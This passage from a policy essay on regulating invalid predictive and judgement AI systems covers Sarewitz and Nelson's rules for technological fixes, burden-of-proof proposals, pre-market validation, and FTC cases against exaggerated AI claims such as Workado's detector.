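Anyone deciding which projects to refuse needs a way to tell promising ones from hopeless ones. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for this in *Nature* in 2008. The ASU News article *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains them by comparing vaccination, a technological success, with teaching children to read, where no method has gained lasting acceptance.

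1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system, because it deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease.

2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have always had opponents, but their effectiveness is hard to dispute.

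3. Research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standard technology that already exists. Vaccine researchers had one to improve, while researchers on reading are still trying to explain how children learn.

The rules do not require a theory of why something works. The first vaccine, for example, came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. A critic therefore cannot dismiss a program just because nobody can explain its predictions, as long as people can check its effects.

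Whether a technology satisfies the rules depends on the problem it is supposed to solve. Suppose a school district has 10,000 exam essays to mark, at six minutes each. Teachers would need 1,000 hours, while a program trained on their past marks could finish in an afternoon. If the problem is the cost of marking, the program satisfies the first rule because it supplies the marks directly, and the third because developers have an existing technology to improve. The second rule is harder to satisfy. The district can measure how often the program agrees with teachers, but if those teachers favoured long essays, the program will too, and its agreement with them will still be high.

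If the problem is that pupils write badly, the same program fails all three rules. A mark improves a pupil's writing only if the pupil understands what went wrong and tries again, which depends on teachers, time and motivation. People also disagree about what good writing is, and engineers have no standard teaching method to improve. The district can expect the program to make marking cheaper, but has no reason to expect it to improve pupils' writing.

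### A presumption against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that civil society now has to show over and over that predictive optimization systems fail, and they would shift the burden of proof to developers. They regard such a system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids each of the seven flaws described earlier. They have written 27 questions for developers to answer, two to five for each flaw.

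They illustrate the need with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. The state hopes to reduce accidents among teenage drivers by 15 percent while licensing 10 percent more teenagers. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as the label. Neighbourhood and wealth predict risk, so families move to improve their children's scores. Teenagers who pass consider themselves safe and drive less carefully, which cancels the early gains. A developer who had to answer the questions first could have foreseen much of this.

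The strength of the presumption depends on how the system is used. A travel agency that advertises to people it predicts will book a holiday has little to justify, but a court that jails people has much more, because it imposes a burden on people who cannot go elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative would leave the system's flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

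Institutions could make some decisions without predicting how each person will fare. A college could acknowledge that nobody can predict well which applicants will do best, and draw lots among those who meet a minimum standard. An agency could also rank people by simple categories. When Covid-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people, instead of calculating each person's risk of death. People could understand these categories, argue about them and plan around them. Lotteries would suit bail decisions less well, since defendants in similar positions expect similar treatment.

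The presumption's main weakness is that it covers only systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future. A college that used such a system to predict applicants' first-year grades would have to justify doing so. If it instead trained a program to copy its admissions officers' past decisions, the presumption would not apply, though the program would also copy the officers' prejudices. The presumption would not have covered Robodebt, which used no machine learning, and it would not cover a program said to detect honesty, because honesty is not a future event.

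### A right to reasonable inferences

Another proposal, from Wachter and Mittelstadt's *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, covers conclusions about the present as well as the future. European data protection law lets people correct the facts an organisation holds about them, but gives them much less control over what the organisation concludes from those facts. Wachter and Mittelstadt attribute this gap partly to the European Court of Justice, which has held that the law is not meant to guarantee accurate decisions.

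Their proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. Suppose a lender judges people's creditworthiness by how they click on a website. Before using the method widely, the lender would have to explain why clicks are an acceptable basis for judging anyone and why the resulting inference is relevant to a loan. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. A reliable method could still fail for being too intrusive, so the right covers both main objections to emotion recognition.

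People could then challenge an inference about themselves. If a lender infers that an applicant is a tenant, the applicant can disprove this by producing the deeds to a house, but they cannot disprove a forecast that they will default within five years. They could only argue that the lender used irrelevant or incomplete data, and the lender would be free to keep its forecast.

Germany had a similar rule for credit scores from 2010, but it is no longer in force. Lenders had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and could not base a prediction on someone's address alone. SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* takes a more hopeful view of current European law, arguing that organisations must already be able to show that the correlations they use justify their decisions. Even if that is correct, they may not have to show it until someone challenges them. Wachter and Mittelstadt's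 proposed right would require them to show it in advance.

The right could fail if companies invoke trade secrets to withhold the details a challenger needs. It could also fail because companies would write their own justifications, and might write them dishonestly. Australian officials left adverse legal advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman about Robodebt, so a duty to explain the scheme might only have produced another misleading document. For this reason, Wachter and Mittelstadt do not want organisations to assess by themselves whether an inference is too invasive.

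### Proof of validity before sale

Medical devices face stricter rules. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that the device is safe and effective before selling it. Raji and colleagues note that the agency's guidelines for AI in medical devices also strongly emphasize how well the software performs.

A sepsis predictor shows what can happen when buyers rely on the seller's figures. In 2017 Epic, a large health technology company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Wang and colleagues, Epic claimed the tool scored 0.76 to 0.83 on the accuracy index described earlier for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers measured a score of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling the standard version.

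A developer whose system judges people should have to prove more than accuracy in predicting the label, since Impact Pro would have passed a test of accuracy alone. One useful kind of evidence is that the system's score also predicts a second measure of the construct. Coston and colleagues describe how developers tested the child welfare score used in Allegheny County. The score predicts whether a child will go into foster care, which depends partly on the authorities' own decisions. The developers found that it also identified children at greater risk of going to hospital with an injury. Hospital records come from a different institution, so this is evidence that the score measures danger to children. It is not conclusive, because the second measure may share the faults of the first. For example, some families may be slower than others to take an injured child to hospital.

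The burden of proof matters most for AI systems whose premises are hardest to check. For example, nobody has a reliable record of how honest people are, so both the seller and the critics of a program that judges honesty from faces would struggle to prove whether it is valid. Requiring the seller to prove validity would therefore keep the program off the market, whereas it could still be sold if critics had to prove it invalid.

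Approval before sale also has weaknesses. Most medical devices that need American clearance get it by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. If regulators allowed this for systems that judge people, one weak product could help many others get approved. Developers also update software often, so a test of one version may be a poor guide to how the next will perform.

### Cases against deceptive claims

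American law already requires companies to have evidence for their advertising claims when they make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore needs to show only that a seller had no good reason to say a task could be done, not that the task is impossible. It can also act against misleading claims without showing that the company intended to deceive anyone or succeeded in doing so.

In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of cases against companies that used AI to deceive people. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen further cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI abilities. Many concerned claims made to other businesses, and in several the FTC also charged suppliers of the misleading sales material. The table shows four recent cases, with descriptions based mostly on *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta,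 2026).

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Its software was 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing | It was 53% accurate on general text | An order to have evidence for future claims |
| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | They targeted advertisements using conversations overheard by smart devices, with consent | They resold email lists, and nobody had consented | $930,000 in total |
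| FBA Machine | Buyers would earn a guaranteed income from online shops run with AI | The promised income did not appear, and buyers lost over $15 million | A $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Buyers of its conversational AI business would probably earn substantial sums | The claims were false or unsupported | An $18 million judgment |

Workado's case is the closest of the four to the systems discussed here, because the company sold judgements about who or what had written a text. The FTC said Workado had trained its model to classify academic writing but advertised it for general use. That is an ordinary data fault, which better training might have reduced. The other three cases concerned promised earnings or, in Cox's case, a technology that did not exist. The FTC did not have to reject a theory about people in any of the four cases.

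In the Cox case, the FTC also said that the service would have been illegal even if it had worked as advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026).

A company can keep selling a product after the FTC issues an order against its claims about that product. Workado may still sell its detector if it can support its claims, and Benesch notes that the company paid no monetary penalty. It faces a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the order. The FTC can also stop unfair practices regardless of how a company words its advertisements, but it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

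The agency has no authority over police departments or other parts of government, and little over banks and insurers. Consumer remedies also do not necessarily help the person a system is used to evaluate. A buyer can claim that a product is unfit for its purpose, but Raji and colleagues explain that compensation under warranty law is roughly limited to the value of the sale. For example, an employer could get its money back for a hiring system while an applicant rejected by that system received nothing.

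### Why "impossible AI" escaped regulation

In a 2024 study, Sharma tried to explain why the United States had done so little about "impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no program could perform. Its three examples were emotion and personality recognition, predictive policing, and guessing gender or sexual orientation. When Sharma wrote, the FTC had warned companies about false claims of what AI could do but had not yet acted on one. Sharma found only one substantive discussion of emotion recognition in Congress after a House hearing in January 2020, although Senator Ron Wyden called the technology "bunk science".

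Sharma gives three reasons. First, Congress struggles to pass laws. Second, American politicians tend to support regulation only after repeated public failures. Third, the grounds for claiming that a task is impossible are disputed. For instance, the federal standards institute described some emotion recognition as experimental work with spurious correlations, which suggests a fault that researchers could fix.

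The third reason is "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a seller's exaggerations. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma replies that this fear might lead to a ban at protests that leaves employers free to use the software, and might also persuade employers that it works. Critics can avoid criti-hype by pointing out that a false reading could also lead the police to arrest the wrong people.

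The FTC's cases since 2024 have shown that a regulator can get around the second obstacle by asking for evidence. California has also passed AB 1883, a law against emotion recognition at work that takes effect in January 2027. But the federal government has become more reluctant to restrict the technology itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review past orders and set aside any that placed an undue burden on innovation.

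That December, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews. The agency had originally argued that users could publish fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, dissented from the original decision, warning of "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". The FTC will no longer hold a company responsible merely because someone might misuse its product, but it still pursues false claims about what a product can do.

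In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. The proposed policy would not cover a seller who sincerely believes that faces reveal character.

### Objections and replies

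Regulators may be poor judges of science. Britain's Home Office cancelled students' visas based on voice evidence it lacked the expertise to check. But the job is easier when the seller has the burden of proof, because the regulator only has to decide whether a particular study supports a particular claim. Regulators can also consult experts, as Congress did about the polygraph. Congress then left the government's exemption from the polygraph law in place, which suggests that a lack of scientific advice was not the main obstacle.

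A second objection is that a ban will prevent the research that could show whether a technology works. This has some force, because critics have wrongly declared several tasks impossible for machines, as the last section showed. Legislators can address much of the objection by banning the use of a system while still allowing research on it. The European bans exempt scientific research, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would require justification only before an organisation uses an inference at scale.

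Some questions need a trial in real conditions. An agency can run one without letting the results affect anybody by having the program score cases while staff decide the same cases without seeing the scores. A legislature that bans a system because it is invalid could also set a date for reviewing the evidence. The review would not help if nobody can say what evidence would count for or against the system's validity, but then the ban is not holding back research that could settle the question.

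Proving that a system is invalid is also harder than proving that it has hurt someone. A Michigan program wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. Any court can understand such harm, but a law that requires proof of it cannot help anyone until somebody has suffered, and it may never help people who do not know that a score was used against them. Requiring the seller to provide evidence that the system is valid avoids both problems. The difficulty of proving invalidity is therefore a better reason to shift the burden of proof to the seller than to ignore the system's premise.

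The hardest objection for me to answer is that a limited law can make a bad practice respectable. The first draft of the European AI Act mainly required organisations to tell people when they were using emotion recognition. Sharma quotes the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who warned that such rules could legitimise a practice with almost no scientific basis. The final Act's ban does not cover policing, and a police force could take this as a sign that the software works on suspects.

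A partial ban protects the people it covers, and campaigners who hold out for a complete one may get nothing. Legislators could reduce the risk from exemptions by requiring anyone who uses one to prove that the system works. A police force that wanted to use emotion recognition, for example, would need evidence that it worked on suspects.

### Weak enforcement and renamed products

Non-technical remedies can fail as badly as technical ones. Some depend on an agency that does not act. Campaigners complained to the FTC about Zoom's use of AI, including for detecting emotions, but according to Sharma the agency had not responded by 2024. Other remedies require too little. Several American states and cities regulate hiring software only by requiring notice to applicants or an audit for bias. Such an audit can show that a tool treats two groups alike, but it does not test whether the tool chooses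 suitable applicants, so a tool that chose at random would also pass.

Sellers can also avoid a ban by renaming a product or changing the data it uses. If a law forbids inferring personality, a company can sell the same score as a measure of "communication style". If the law covers only faces, the company can use voices or written answers. A legislature could prevent this by regulating the decision instead of the product. Anyone who used a score to hire someone, jail them or cut off their benefits would then need evidence that it was valid for that purpose, whatever the seller called it.

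American employment law can require an employer to show that a hiring test predicts what it is supposed to predict if the test rejects one group much more often than another. Even then, Sharma found that the federal employment regulator's guidance on AI dealt only with unequal results, not with validity. An employer whose honesty score was equally meaningless for every group would probably never have to show that the score was valid.
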